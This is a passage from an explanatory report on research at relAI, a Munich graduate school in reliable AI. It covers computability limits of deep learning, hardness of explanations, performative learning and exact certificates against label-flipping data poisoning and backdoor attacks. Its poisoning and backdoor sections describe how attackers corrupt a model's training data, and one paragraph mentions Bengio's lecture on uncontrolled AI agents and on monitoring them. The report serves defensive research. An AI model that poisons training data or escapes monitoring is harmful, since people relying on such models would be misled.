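# relAI's research on the mathematical and algorithmic foundations of reliable AI

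## The school and its definition of reliable AI

The Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI) is a graduate school in Munich that trains master's and doctoral students in artificial intelligence. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) run it. Its students and their supervisors study how to build AI systems that do no harm, withstand attacks, keep data confidential and respect social norms. In the mathematical part of this work, researchers prove what an AI system can and cannot guarantee, or design algorithms with guarantees. The rest concerns particular uses of AI, such as medicine and robotics.

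In its statement of purpose for the school, TUM argues that a lack of reliability limits the adoption of AI by industry and society. It says people need to be able to count on, for example, robots not to endanger life and systems to keep data confidential. Stephan Günnemann, a professor of data analytics and machine learning at TUM and one of the school's two directors, made a similar argument in an interview for *Zuse School relAI*, a German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) page about the school. He said that people will not want to use AI methods in society unless they are secure and reliable.

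### Funding, people and structure

relAI is one of three Konrad Zuse Schools, which take their name from the German computer inventor. The other two are ELIZA, which the Technical University of Darmstadt coordinates, and SECAI in Dresden and Leipzig. DAAD announced the three in May 2022, in DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools* (2022), along with €24 million from the federal research ministry for the programme as a whole. The ministry, which has since changed its name to the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, supplies the money and DAAD passes it on. According to DAAD's *Context and programme objectives*, the programme belongs to the German government's AI strategy, which puts the emphasis on trustworthiness, ethical standards and European values.

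Funding for relAI began in July 2022. A kick-off event followed in September, and the first students were due to start in October, according to LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022). Günnemann directs the school with Gitta Kutyniok, who holds LMU's Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. The founding steering committee also included Sandra Hirche, Daniel Rückert, and LMU's Frauke Kreuter and Eyke Hüllermeier.

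The school's fellows, who are researchers employed by universities or research institutes, supervise and teach its students. Each master's student works with one fellow and one doctoral candidate. Each doctoral candidate has a team of fellows and external partners, and Günnemann told DAAD that these teams combine specialists in methods with specialists in applications. DAAD lists 33 academic fellows, but the figure is undated and probably old, since the same page lacks a research area the school added in 2025.

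Four LMU researchers became fellows in the spring of 2026. The April issue of AI-HUB@LMU's *Latest Updates* (2026), a newsletter about AI at the university, lists Björn Eskofier, who works on AI support for therapy decisions, and Valentin Hofmann, who works on language models, as new fellows. The May issue of LMU's *Latest Updates* (2026) adds Barbara Plank and Carsten Marr. Plank studies robustness, interpretability and how systems perform on data unlike their training data, while Marr builds interpretable models for biomedical prediction. Adding these four to the 33 may not give the current total, because other fellows may have joined or left.

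In a July 2023 press release on the science news service idw, Kutyniok said the school had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates, and room for 15 new master's students and 10 new doctoral candidates each year. The school has very likely grown since then. In DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*, Nil Ayday, who arrived as a master's student in a first cohort of twelve and is now writing a doctoral thesis at relAI, describes steady growth.

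According to DAAD, master's students in the Zuse programme receive up to 992 euros a month for up to two years, and doctoral candidates can hold a salaried position for three years. relAI also has associated doctoral candidates, who follow the same curriculum and receive travel grants. Third parties pay their salaries, which matters when deciding which research belongs to the school.

### Four properties

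DAAD describes reliable AI through four properties: safety, security, privacy and responsibility. The table gives DAAD's meaning for each. The right-hand column adds technical topics common in the research literature and is an interpretation, not the school's own scheme.

| Property | Aim, as DAAD describes it | Technical topics that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI tools should cause no harm or danger | Uncertainty quantification; robustness to accidental changes in the data |
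| Security | AI systems should be as resilient as possible to attacks and information leaks | Robustness to deliberate manipulation |
| Privacy | Data should stay protected and confidential | Limits on what an output reveals about any one person |
| Responsibility | AI systems should implement social norms and ethical principles | Explainability; fairness |

Robustness, meaning that a system's output stays stable when its data change somewhat, falls under both safety and security, depending on what causes the change. A scratched camera lens is a safety problem, while a sticker put on a road sign to make a car misread it is a security problem, though the mathematics may be the same. Uncertainty quantification, which measures how far a prediction can be trusted, fits best under safety, since a system that can flag uncertain predictions can pass difficult cases to a person. Explainability (giving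 reasons for an output that people can understand) seems closest to responsibility, because somebody who loses a benefit because of an algorithm may be owed a reason. But engineers also use explanations to find faults, which serves safety. Privacy and security overlap even in DAAD's wording, since an attacker who extracts a patient's record from a medical system has both caused an information leak and broken confidentiality.

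The school studies all four properties in each of its research areas. These are the mathematical and algorithmic foundations (the foundations strand) and three fields of application: medicine and healthcare, robotics and interacting systems, and algorithmic decision-making, which includes uses such as deciding who receives public support. In October 2025, AI-HUB@LMU's *Latest Updates* (2025) reported a new area, Learning & Instruction, under Jochen Kuhn of LMU and Enkelejda Kasneci of TUM. It covers tutoring systems, digital learning assistants and automatic feedback, and its listed topics include explainability, privacy and fairness.

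The list of properties seems to be open-ended. TUM's statement of purpose gives safety, security and the preservation of privacy as examples, and addresses responsibility only by asking for experts who consider the implications of AI for society. The school's call for doctoral candidates, published in Afroscientric's *PhD Positions in Reliable AI* (2025), lists all four, also as examples. Neither text ranks them, so the definition gives researchers no rule for deciding, for instance, whether to give up some accuracy in a diagnosis to protect patients' data.

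It is unclear whether "harm or danger" includes the risks that some researchers expect from highly capable AI, such as people losing control of it. DAAD's description of the school mentions manipulation, cyberattacks and espionage but not loss of control. This omission does not show whether the school is sceptical of such risks or agrees with those who expect them. Individual members have taken part in the debate. AI-HUB@LMU announced Kutyniok as a panellist for a discussion after an October 2025 lecture in Munich by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on avoiding catastrophic risks from uncontrolled AI agency. Bengio proposed using trustworthy systems without goals of their own to monitor more powerful ones. Kutyniok's place on the panel does not show that she or the school shares his view.

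### From an aim to a guarantee

The definition lacks a measurable threshold for research to aim at. "As resilient as possible", for example, doesn't specify how resilient a system must be to pass. Kutyniok herself has argued that responsible AI needs measurable criteria to guide how systems behave, in comments on autonomous AI agents summarised in the January 2026 issue of AI-HUB@LMU's *Latest Updates*. In the meantime, researchers have to formally define the property they study in each paper. Four basic concepts make this possible.

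In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". Engineers choose a general form for the function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An algorithm then sets the parameters so that the outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. Each example often consists of an input and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Someone who tampers with the training data can therefore damage the model without changing it directly.

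A threat model is a precise statement of what an attacker may change, and how much. For example, it might let the attacker alter every pixel of an image slightly, or change only ten labels in the training data. A guarantee is a proven statement that some property holds under stated assumptions. For guarantees against attacks, the threat model is the most important assumption.

Take the informal aim that a system should withstand attacks. Let *f* be a trained model and *x* an input with several numerical features. The threat model allows an attacker to replace *x* with any *x′* in which no feature differs from the original by more than a number *ε*. The formal counterpart of the aim is then:

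*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* that the threat model allows.

One can check this by hand for a very simple model. Suppose the model computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ from two features and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (3, 1), the score is 5. The attacker's best move is to lower the first feature by *ε* and raise the second by *ε*, which reduces the score by 3*ε*. The output therefore stays "yes" under any allowed attack as long as *ε* is smaller than 5/3. With a larger *ε*, the attacker can bring the score below zero and change the output. A proof of this kind for a single prediction is a robustness certificate. It is much harder to obtain for a neural network, where the score depends on the features in a complicated way and the worst attack is difficult to identify.

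Unlike the informal aim, the formal version can be checked, but it is narrower because it covers only one input and one kind of change. An attacker who rotates an image may change many pixels by more than *ε*, which the guarantee does not cover. Someone also has to choose *ε*, and the definition does not determine which value is realistic in a hospital or on a road. A stable answer can also be wrong. A model that answers "yes" to every input satisfies the condition for every *ε* but is useless, which is why researchers usually report accuracy alongside robustness.

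Guarantees also differ in what they cover. The one above covers the worst case, so it holds for every permitted change. A statistical guarantee holds with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a set of answers that contains the true one in, say, 90% of cases. For privacy, the most common formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect an algorithm's output. If a model withstands every attack that researchers try in an experiment, the result is useful evidence but not a guarantee, because someone may later find a better attack.

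Responsibility is the hardest of the four properties to treat in this way. People disagree about social norms, and a formula can capture only the norm its author picked. Researchers can still make parts of the problem precise. In algorithmic decision-making, for example, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst Off* by Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Carlos Perdomo examines the choice between better predicting who needs help and helping more people. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and, according to AI-HUB@LMU's *Latest Updates* (2025) for December, uses data from German employment offices.

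### Which papers count as the school's

This report treats a paper as part of relAI's research if at least one author is a fellow or student of the school, or if the authors acknowledge funding from relAI. In its presentation of the Zuse Schools, DAAD similarly treats the publications and prizes of relAI's fellows and students as the school's achievements.

This rule is generous, and some papers it covers are more closely connected to the school than others. A funding acknowledgement shows that the school funded the work, or at least an author. A student's name shows that the research was done during training at the school, although associated candidates are paid from elsewhere. A fellow's name shows less, since fellows have their own chairs, grants and research groups, and many would probably have written the same paper without relAI. The school's role is sometimes easier to trace. For example,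 Perdomo, now at New York University, told DAAD that a research stay by a relAI researcher had led to a joint prize-winning publication.

Other institutions can often claim the same paper. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a research centre, involves many of the same people as relAI. Hofmann became a relAI fellow in the spring of 2026 and joined MCML as a principal investigator around the same time. In a job advertisement on Expert Recruiting, Kutyniok's chair lists relAI, MCML and a project on energy-efficient computing among the initiatives it takes part in. A university, a graduate school and a research centre may therefore all correctly list the same paper from such a group, and adding their lists together would count it three times.

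## Proofs about the limits of computation, explanation and learning

For some tasks, no algorithm can guarantee a small error, however much time and memory the computer has. Gitta Kutyniok, one of relAI's two directors, and Holger Boche, an information theorist at TUM, have been working with colleagues at LMU to find such limits in deep learning and the mathematics it relies on. Most of their papers on the subject acknowledge funding from relAI.

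### How a digital computer handles real numbers

The standard mathematical model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It follows a finite program, works on strings of symbols and never runs out of time or memory. Since it cannot hold all the digits of a number such as √2, it works with fractions that come ever closer to the number. A real number *x* is computable if some Turing machine can produce fractions *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on such that

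|*r*ₖ − *x*| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ for every *k*.

For √2 and *k* = 10, the fraction 1.414 is accurate enough, because its error is about 0.0002 and the definition allows about 0.001. Many sequences describe the same number, and all are equally valid.

A function *f* is computable if a single Turing machine can turn any valid sequence for *x* into a valid sequence for *f*(*x*). The user chooses an error bound, and the program works out how precisely it has to read *x* and stops with an answer inside the bound. Most difficulties arise because the program must stop after finitely many readings. For example, no program can decide for every pair of computable numbers whether they are equal. The program will eventually detect a difference if there is one, but if the numbers are equal it will keep reading forever, because the next digit could always reveal a difference.

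### No general algorithm for the pseudoinverse

Engineers and statisticians use matrices, rectangular tables of numbers, to write systems of linear equations. Only some matrices have an inverse that solves the system exactly, but every matrix has a pseudoinverse, which gives the best-fitting solution when no exact one exists. In *Turing meets Moore-Penrose*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) proved that no digital algorithm can compute the pseudoinverse of every matrix, even approximately.

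A one-by-one matrix, which is just a number, shows why. The pseudoinverse of *x* is 1/*x*, except that the pseudoinverse of 0 is 0. The inputs 0 and 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) therefore have pseudoinverses 0 and 1,048,576. Suppose a program receives the input 0 as a sequence of zeros and has to answer to within 1. It stops after some number *k* of readings and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If the input is instead 2⁻ᵏ, the first *k* readings may also all be zero, since zero is close enough each time, so the program stops at the same point with the same output. But the right answer is 2ᵏ. Even smaller inputs can start with the same zeros and lead to larger errors, so no finite error bound holds. A program that reads further before stopping has the same problem with smaller inputs.

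The theorem itself covers matrices with at least two rows and two columns. The proof uses the same jump, hidden in a matrix with the entries 1 and 2⁻ⁿ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let *A*† be the pseudoinverse of *A*, let ‖*A*‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let *g* be any function that a digital computer can compute. Then, for any fixed size of at least two by two,

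sup ‖*A*† − *g*(*A*)‖ = ∞, taken over all matrices *A* of that size with ‖*A*‖ ≤ √2.

The errors have no upper limit, even when all the entries of the input are small. The result holds even under the weakest definition of computability in common use.

Textbooks contain methods that provably converge to the pseudoinverse, but no computable stopping rule works for every matrix. One method repeats the step *A*ₖ = 2*A*ₖ₋₁ − *A*ₖ₋₁*AA*ₖ₋₁. If *A* is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2⁻²⁰, and the method starts from *A* itself, the second entry begins at about one millionth and roughly doubles at each step. It therefore needs more than 40 steps to come close to its correct value, 1,048,576. A program that stops once the entries change by less than 0.001 will stop immediately, with the second entry still near 0.

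Boche and colleagues also show that an algorithm does exist for all matrices of full rank, meaning that either the rows or the columns are independent of each other. A single number *x* has full rank if it is not 0, so the program reads until *x* is clearly different from 0 and then divides. The user has to know in advance that the matrix has full rank, because a program can confirm this but cannot always rule it out.

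### Image reconstruction and deep learning

Medical scanners raise a similar problem. A scanner records measurements *y* = *Ax* + *e*, where *x* is the image, *A* describes how the scanner measures and *e* is noise. There are usually fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the data. Basis pursuit, a standard method, chooses one with the smallest total of absolute values among those that fit to within a tolerance *τ*:

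minimise |*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ| subject to ‖*Ax* − *y*‖ ≤ *τ*.

Researchers now often train neural networks to do the reconstruction. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) showed in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* that, for a fixed tolerance between 0 and 1/4, no algorithm, including one that trains a network, can find such a solution for every *A* of a given size. Every computable method has a worst-case error of at least 1/4, even if the measurements have length at most 1 and the matrices are bounded. For the lasso, a related method that penalises large values, the figure is 1/8.

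A case with two pixels shows where the error comes from. Suppose the scanner takes one measurement, *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂, which equals 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. If both weights are close to 1, the solution puts about 0.9 in the pixel with the slightly larger weight and nothing in the other. A program that reads only approximations of the weights cannot always determine which is larger, and any output it gives in that case is at least about 0.64 away from one of the two possible solutions.

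The theorem assumes that one algorithm must handle every *A*. A hospital's scanner has a particular *A*, which its engineers know, so a more specialised algorithm might work there. The obstacle is in training, since running a trained network is computable under mild conditions. According to the paper, the barrier may also be unrelated to the instabilities seen in today's networks.

However, the group also showed, in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022), that a Blum-Shub-Smale machine can solve inverse problems of this kind. This is an idealised computer that stores and compares real numbers exactly, so in the two-pixel case it would simply compare the weights. They acknowledged that no such device existed. It is doubtful that one ever will, because physical devices are noisy, and a machine that receives only approximate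 inputs faces essentially the same limits as a digital one.

### The algorithmic transparency requirement

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) applied these results to regulation such as the European AI Act. They define algorithmic transparency as the ability of lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people to see the factors that determine an algorithm's decision. Their minimum technical condition for transparency is that the output depends only on the input *x*, not on which of the many valid sequences of fractions is used to describe *x*.

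One theorem shows that a transparent digital algorithm for solving a problem exists exactly when the problem is computable. The general reconstruction problem is not computable, so no transparent digital algorithm solves it.

The theorem follows quickly from the definitions, so its importance depends on whether the condition deserves to be called "transparency". The condition is much weaker than what a lawyer or a patient would mean by the word. A trained network with billions of parameters can meet it even if nobody can explain why the network rejected a particular loan application. Boche and colleagues present the condition as necessary, not sufficient. They also accept that people might adopt systems that fail to meet it, such as self-driving cars that reduce accidents on average, but they expect disputes over liability. They suspect that human judgement would not fully meet the condition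 either.

### Classification with exact and rounded numbers

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024), Boche, Fojtik and colleagues studied systems that sort inputs into classes. If the inputs are real numbers and two classes come arbitrarily close to each other, no program can classify every input correctly. This affects even a simple model that outputs "yes" when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is above zero, because a program cannot always tell whether that value is exactly zero or slightly above it. The problem can disappear if a gap separates the classes. For example, if one class lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3, a program only needs to check whether the input is below 1.5.

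For every training algorithm and every sample size, there is a network whose parameters the algorithm cannot recover, even approximately, from any sample of that size generated by the network. Networks with very different parameters can behave almost identically, so this limit is less serious than it sounds. There is also a proof that some algorithm can always match the network's outputs on the training data to any chosen accuracy.

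Another negative result concerns systems that ask for help when they are about to fail. If a problem is not computable to the required accuracy on a connected set of inputs, no program can raise an alarm for exactly those inputs on which an algorithm errs by more than the required accuracy allows. A program could still err on the side of caution by reading a score to three decimals and referring every input whose score is near zero to a person, though some of these alarms would be false.

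Most of these limits disappear when all numbers are quantized (rounded to a fixed number of digits). Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of rounded inputs is computable, because the set is finite and a program can store the answer for each input in a table. They also prove that an algorithm can find a network with rounded parameters that matches the training data exactly, provided such a network generated the data. For instance, the algorithm could try every possible combination of parameters until one fits.

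Neither result makes the task practical. Even for grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the table needs about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries. The table must also contain the right answers, which are what the engineers want to find out.

### Do the limits matter in practice?

Sensor readings are accurate to only a few digits, and real inputs rarely fall exactly where the answer changes abruptly, so a practitioner might reasonably ignore all the negative theorems.

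Boche and colleagues have a good answer to the point about digits. In their paper on inverse problems, they note that numbers such as π and √2 turn up inside calculations even if every input is a fraction. In later work with Fojtik, they add that rounding replaces the original problem with another one. If the original problem is not computable, no program can check for every input whether the two have nearly the same answer. For example, 2⁻²⁰ rounded to five decimals is 0. The computer correctly returns 0 as the pseudoinverse of the rounded number, but the pseudoinverse of the original is 1,048,576. As the researchers acknowledge, this difficulty does not arise if the problem was about whole numbers or stored pixels from the start.

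The theorems do not show how rare the bad inputs are. Boche and colleagues consider measuring how large the set of failures is, but set the idea aside because it gives no guarantee for an individual input. That is a fair reason if every scan needs a guarantee, but a hospital might be content to know that failures are very rare.

Impossibility proofs are mainly useful for checking promises about deployed systems. A company that advertises basis-pursuit reconstructions with a guaranteed error below 1/4 for every measurement matrix of a given size is promising something no digital computer can deliver. Its product may still work well on the scanners it was built for. The proof also does not rule out guarantees for one particular model, such as exact certificates against poisoned training data.

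### The difficulty of finding short explanations

An explanation for a neural network's decision can be computable but take far too long to find. Jan Macdonald, Stephan Wäldchen, Sascha Hauch and Kutyniok studied this problem in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), three years before relAI began. They explain a decision by finding the smallest part of the input that nearly preserves the output when the rest is replaced with random values.

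Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an input and *S* a set of its features. Let *y* be an input that agrees with *x* on *S* and has random values everywhere else. The distortion of *S* is the average squared change in the output (up to a constant factor):

*D*(*S*) = E[(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*))²].

The explanation is the smallest *S* whose distortion is below a chosen limit. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that describes how short a message can be for a given loss of accuracy.

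Suppose *f* outputs 1 when at least two of three binary features are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 0). Keeping the first two features fixes the output, so their distortion is 0. If we keep only the first and toss a fair coin for each of the others, the output changes to 0 with probability 1/4, which is the distortion. The explanation needs two features if we tolerate no distortion, and one if we tolerate 1/4.

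Three features have only eight subsets, so all of them can be checked, but *d* features have 2ᵈ, and checking each one requires averaging over a potentially huge number of random completions. The paper proves that deciding whether a sufficiently small set exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which contains NP and probably much harder problems too. Even approximating the smallest size within any non-trivial factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can therefore guarantee a result much better than giving the whole input as the explanation, which is useless.

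This result, too, applies to the worst case, and many real classifiers may be easier. The paper's heuristic, which gives each pixel a degree of relevance, did well in image experiments, especially for short explanations. Users of such a tool cannot assume that the highlighted region is the smallest possible, but they can test it by filling in the rest of the image at random many times and recording how much the output changes. The outcome depends on how they choose the random values, since an image full of random pixels may look like nothing the classifier has seen before.

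### When predictions change the people predicted

Learning theory usually assumes that predictions do not affect what they predict, but in public services they often do. If an employment office sends a woman on a training course because it predicts that she will stay unemployed, she may find a job and make the prediction wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on a sample works for the whole population when its predictions have such effects. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, who also co-wrote the prize-winning paper on identifying the worst off, works at LMU and acknowledges funding from the Konrad Zuse Schools programme, presumably through relAI, its Munich school.

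The paper's first main theorem covers a pilot project, in which only the people in the sample react. An office trains a model on *n* people, uses it, and retrains it on the same people after some of them have changed. At most *m* of them change in any round, and the office trains *T* times in total. The excess risk is the amount by which the final model's average error on the population exceeds that of the best model of the same type. With probability at least 1 − 2*δ*,

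excess risk ≤ *E* + *c* · (*m*/*n*)^(1/*p*) · (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*T*−2)).

Here *E* is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as *n* grows and increases as *δ* gets smaller. The constant *c* depends on the spread of the data and on how sensitive the model and its errors are to changes in the data. The number *p*, which is at least 1, comes from the measure of distance between datasets. The number *q* equals *s*(1 + *L*), where *s* measures how strongly people's data respond to the model and *L* measures how strongly the trained model responds to the data. With only one round of training, the sum is zero.

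If *q* is 1/2, the sum never exceeds 2, however often the office retrains, but if *q* is 2, it reaches 1,023 after eleven rounds. A larger sample helps only if a smaller share of people react, because *m*/*n* stays the same if, say, 3% react in every sample.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The bound only partly supports this. It gets weaker as more people react, but the actual error may be well below it, and people could change in ways that leave the model as accurate as before.

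Further theorems cover cases in which the population reacts too. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks good in the pilot but fails afterwards. The authors recommend using the initial model, which has the tightest guarantee, and estimating from the later samples how strongly the population will react.

They illustrate the bounds with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. In one group of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. For a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the bound implies with 95% confidence that the average error on the population exceeds the error on the retraining data by at most about 0.3. Reactions account for 0.29 of this and sampling for 0.01. A gap of 0.3 is large, since a model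 that gives everyone a 50% chance has an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

In a second exercise with 41,585 people, the authors simulated training courses for those with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1% to 50%, and assumed that every participant found a job. The bound grew as this share increased.

The paper presents all this as an illustration rather than an application, since an application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available. The 1,816 changes therefore cannot be attributed to a prediction model. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly an error function shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but deep neural networks generally do not, so an employment office using one would need a different theorem. An office with a simple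 model could use the bound if it found credible values for *s* and the other constants.

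## Certificates against poisoned training data

People who react to a model's predictions can change its training data without meaning any harm. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the data on purpose. Label flipping is a simple kind of data poisoning in which the attacker changes some of the labels but not the inputs, for example by marking spam emails as legitimate.

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) found that flipping one training label can cut a common model's accuracy by 50% on a small dataset about members of a karate club. Defences such as filtering out suspicious examples can fail against stronger attacks, so Stephan Günnemann, Debarghya Ghoshdastidar and colleagues at TUM have developed robustness certificates for models trained on poisoned data. Two of the group's papers on label flipping acknowledge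 funding from the Konrad Zuse Schools programme.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and *m* training examples with labels *y*. The attacker may flip up to *r* labels. Let *f*_ỹ be the model that training produces from the poisoned labels *ỹ*, let *t* be a test input, and let *s* be the sign of the original model's output for *t*. The attacker wants to

minimise *s* · *f*_ỹ(*t*) over all *ỹ* that differ from *y* in at most *r* places.

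If the minimum is above zero, no allowed attack can change the prediction. Finding this minimum is hard because every choice of labels *ỹ* leads to a different model. The problem has two levels of optimisation, since the attacker first picks the labels and training then picks the parameters that fit them best. Such problems are NP-hard even if both levels are linear.

A certificate can be exact or incomplete. If a prediction withstands at most seven flips, an exact certificate proves seven, while an incomplete one might prove only four, and its user cannot tell whether a fifth would change the prediction. Incomplete certificates also make models harder to compare, since one model may look weaker than another only because its proof is looser.

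Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, took the first step with a method called QPCert. It covers attackers who slightly change the features of training examples, and backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also changes the test input. Earlier poisoning certificates for neural networks treated the network as a black box, whereas QPCert takes into account how the network learns. Its certificates are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify predictions that are robust. In a comparison with real attacks, they came close to the true limit for small feature changes but fell further short for large ones.

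### LabelCert, step by step

Sabanayagam and colleagues then developed LabelCert, the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. It starts by replacing the network with something simpler. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs *i* and *j* are from the network's point of view:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = E[⟨∇*f*(*x*ᵢ), ∇*f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩].

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how strongly the output for *x* responds to each parameter, and E averages over the parameters' random initial values. If *Q*ᵢⱼ is large, a training step on example *j* also moves the output for example *i* a lot. In an infinitely wide network, these similarities stay constant during training, so they determine what the network learns.

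With a common training objective, the soft-margin loss, such a network ends up making the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses the NTK. A support vector machine is an older type of classifier that gives each training example a weight *α*ᵢ between 0 and a constant *C*, and predicts the sign of

*p*ₜ = *ỹ*₁*α*₁*Q*ₜ₁ + … + *ỹ*ₘ*α*ₘ*Q*ₜₘ.

Each example votes for its own label, and examples similar to the test input count for more.

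The second step removes the inner training problem. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so one can recognise a solution without running the training. Let *g*ᵢ be the machine's output for training example *i*, multiplied by that example's label. The weights are optimal exactly when every example satisfies one of these conditions:

- *g*ᵢ > 1 and *α*ᵢ = 0 (the example is safely on the right side and has no vote);
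- *g*ᵢ < 1 and *α*ᵢ = *C* (the example is on the wrong side, or too close to the boundary, and has the largest possible vote);
- *g*ᵢ = 1 and *α*ᵢ is anywhere from 0 to *C*.

The researchers add these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints. This leaves a single optimisation over labels and weights together.

The third step deals with products such as *ỹ*ᵢ*α*ᵢ, which make the problem non-linear. Since a label can only be +1 or −1, linear inequalities can express the product *z*ᵢ = *ỹ*ᵢ*α*ᵢ without any error:

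−*α*ᵢ ≤ *z*ᵢ ≤ *α*ᵢ and *α*ᵢ − *C*(1 − *ỹ*ᵢ) ≤ *z*ᵢ ≤ *C*(1 + *ỹ*ᵢ) − *α*ᵢ.

For *ỹ*ᵢ = 1 the inequalities force *z*ᵢ to equal *α*ᵢ, and for *ỹ*ᵢ = −1 they force it to equal −*α*ᵢ. QPCert cannot use this method because its attacker changes the features, and therefore the similarities, so the problem contains products of two continuous variables. Gosch and colleagues replaced these products with upper and lower bounds, which makes their certificates incomplete.

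The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has three yes-or-no variables, one for its label and two for which of the earlier conditions it meets. Standard software can solve such programs if they are small enough. If the optimum is above zero, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solution contains a set of label flips that changes the prediction.

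### Certifying one prediction or the whole test set

A sample-wise certificate covers one prediction at a time, so it assumes the attacker can choose different flips for each test input. But a company usually trains its model once, so the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all test inputs. A collective certificate computes how many predictions a single attack can change. Suppose there are three predictions, and the attacker has one flip, which can change any one of them but never two. The sample-wise certificates then guarantee none of the predictions, while the collective certificate guarantees that two of the three stay the same. Günnemann's group at TUM introduced collective certificates in 2021, for attacks on a model's input.

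Sabanayagam and colleagues tested both kinds on graph neural networks. These models classify the items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using each item's features and connections. Such tasks often have few labels, which suits a method that slows down as the number of labels grows. The team used real networks of papers, political blogs and Wikipedia pages, as well as artificial networks, mostly with ten labels per class. They compared seven graph models with a plain neural network that ignores the connections.

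On Cora-MLb, a two-class citation network with 20 labels, the models differed widely in how well they withstood one flipped label. APPNP, which spreads information through the network much as Google's PageRank does, had a sample-wise certified accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that it classified this share of the papers correctly and provably would still do so after any single flip. The figure was 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph model, and 22.7% for the plain neural network. Tasks with more classes were harder. On Citeseer, with six classes and 120 labels, a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) was right 66% of the time, but its certified accuracy was 10.7% for one flip and zero for two.

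The collective results for Cora-MLb are much higher. The table gives the percentage of predictions, correct or not, that no single attack can change. SGC is a GCN without its non-linear step.

| Flips allowed (of 20 labels) | GCN | SGC | APPNP | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 38.8 |
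| 5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 17.2 |

With four flips, the sample-wise certificates could not guarantee a single prediction of any graph model.

No model was the most robust on every dataset. In the sample-wise tests, APPNP led on Cora-MLb, a GCN with extra connections between layers led on the two-class version of Citeseer, and SGC led on one type of artificial network. More generally, information about connections helped against weak attacks but could hurt against strong ones, and additional layers usually made models less robust. The certificates are exact for each trained model, but the rankings are still uncertain. Each collective figure for a real network is an average over five runs with 50 test items each, and in the row for two flips, the three graph models' results vary by around ten percentage points between runs. The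 0.8-point gap between SGC and APPNP in that row is therefore too small to show which is more robust.

The table also shows a plateau that the researchers had not expected. Robustness falls quickly over the first three flips, hardly changes up to the sixth, and has collapsed by the tenth. The plateau appeared to some degree on all the datasets, most clearly for the political blogs, and its cause is unknown. A few flips may be enough to push almost every prediction into one class. Items the model already put in that class would not change, and to move them too, the attacker would have to reverse nearly everything the model had learned. This conjecture would fit a plateau slightly above 40% in a two-class task.

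### Certificates for larger datasets

Computing a sample-wise certificate for a two-class network took seconds to minutes, while a collective one took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. Sabanayagam and colleagues say the only alternative, trying all possible attacks, is infeasible beyond one or two label flips. That seems too pessimistic for their smallest tasks, since there are only 60,459 ways to flip between one and six of 20 labels, and a support vector machine trains on 20 examples almost instantly. But with 120 labels and six classes, there are about 57 trillion ways to change exactly six labels.

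In practice LabelCert can handle a few hundred labels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, it would need about 1.5 million yes-or-no variables. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a way around this, which they call ScaLabelCert. They choose *C* so small that

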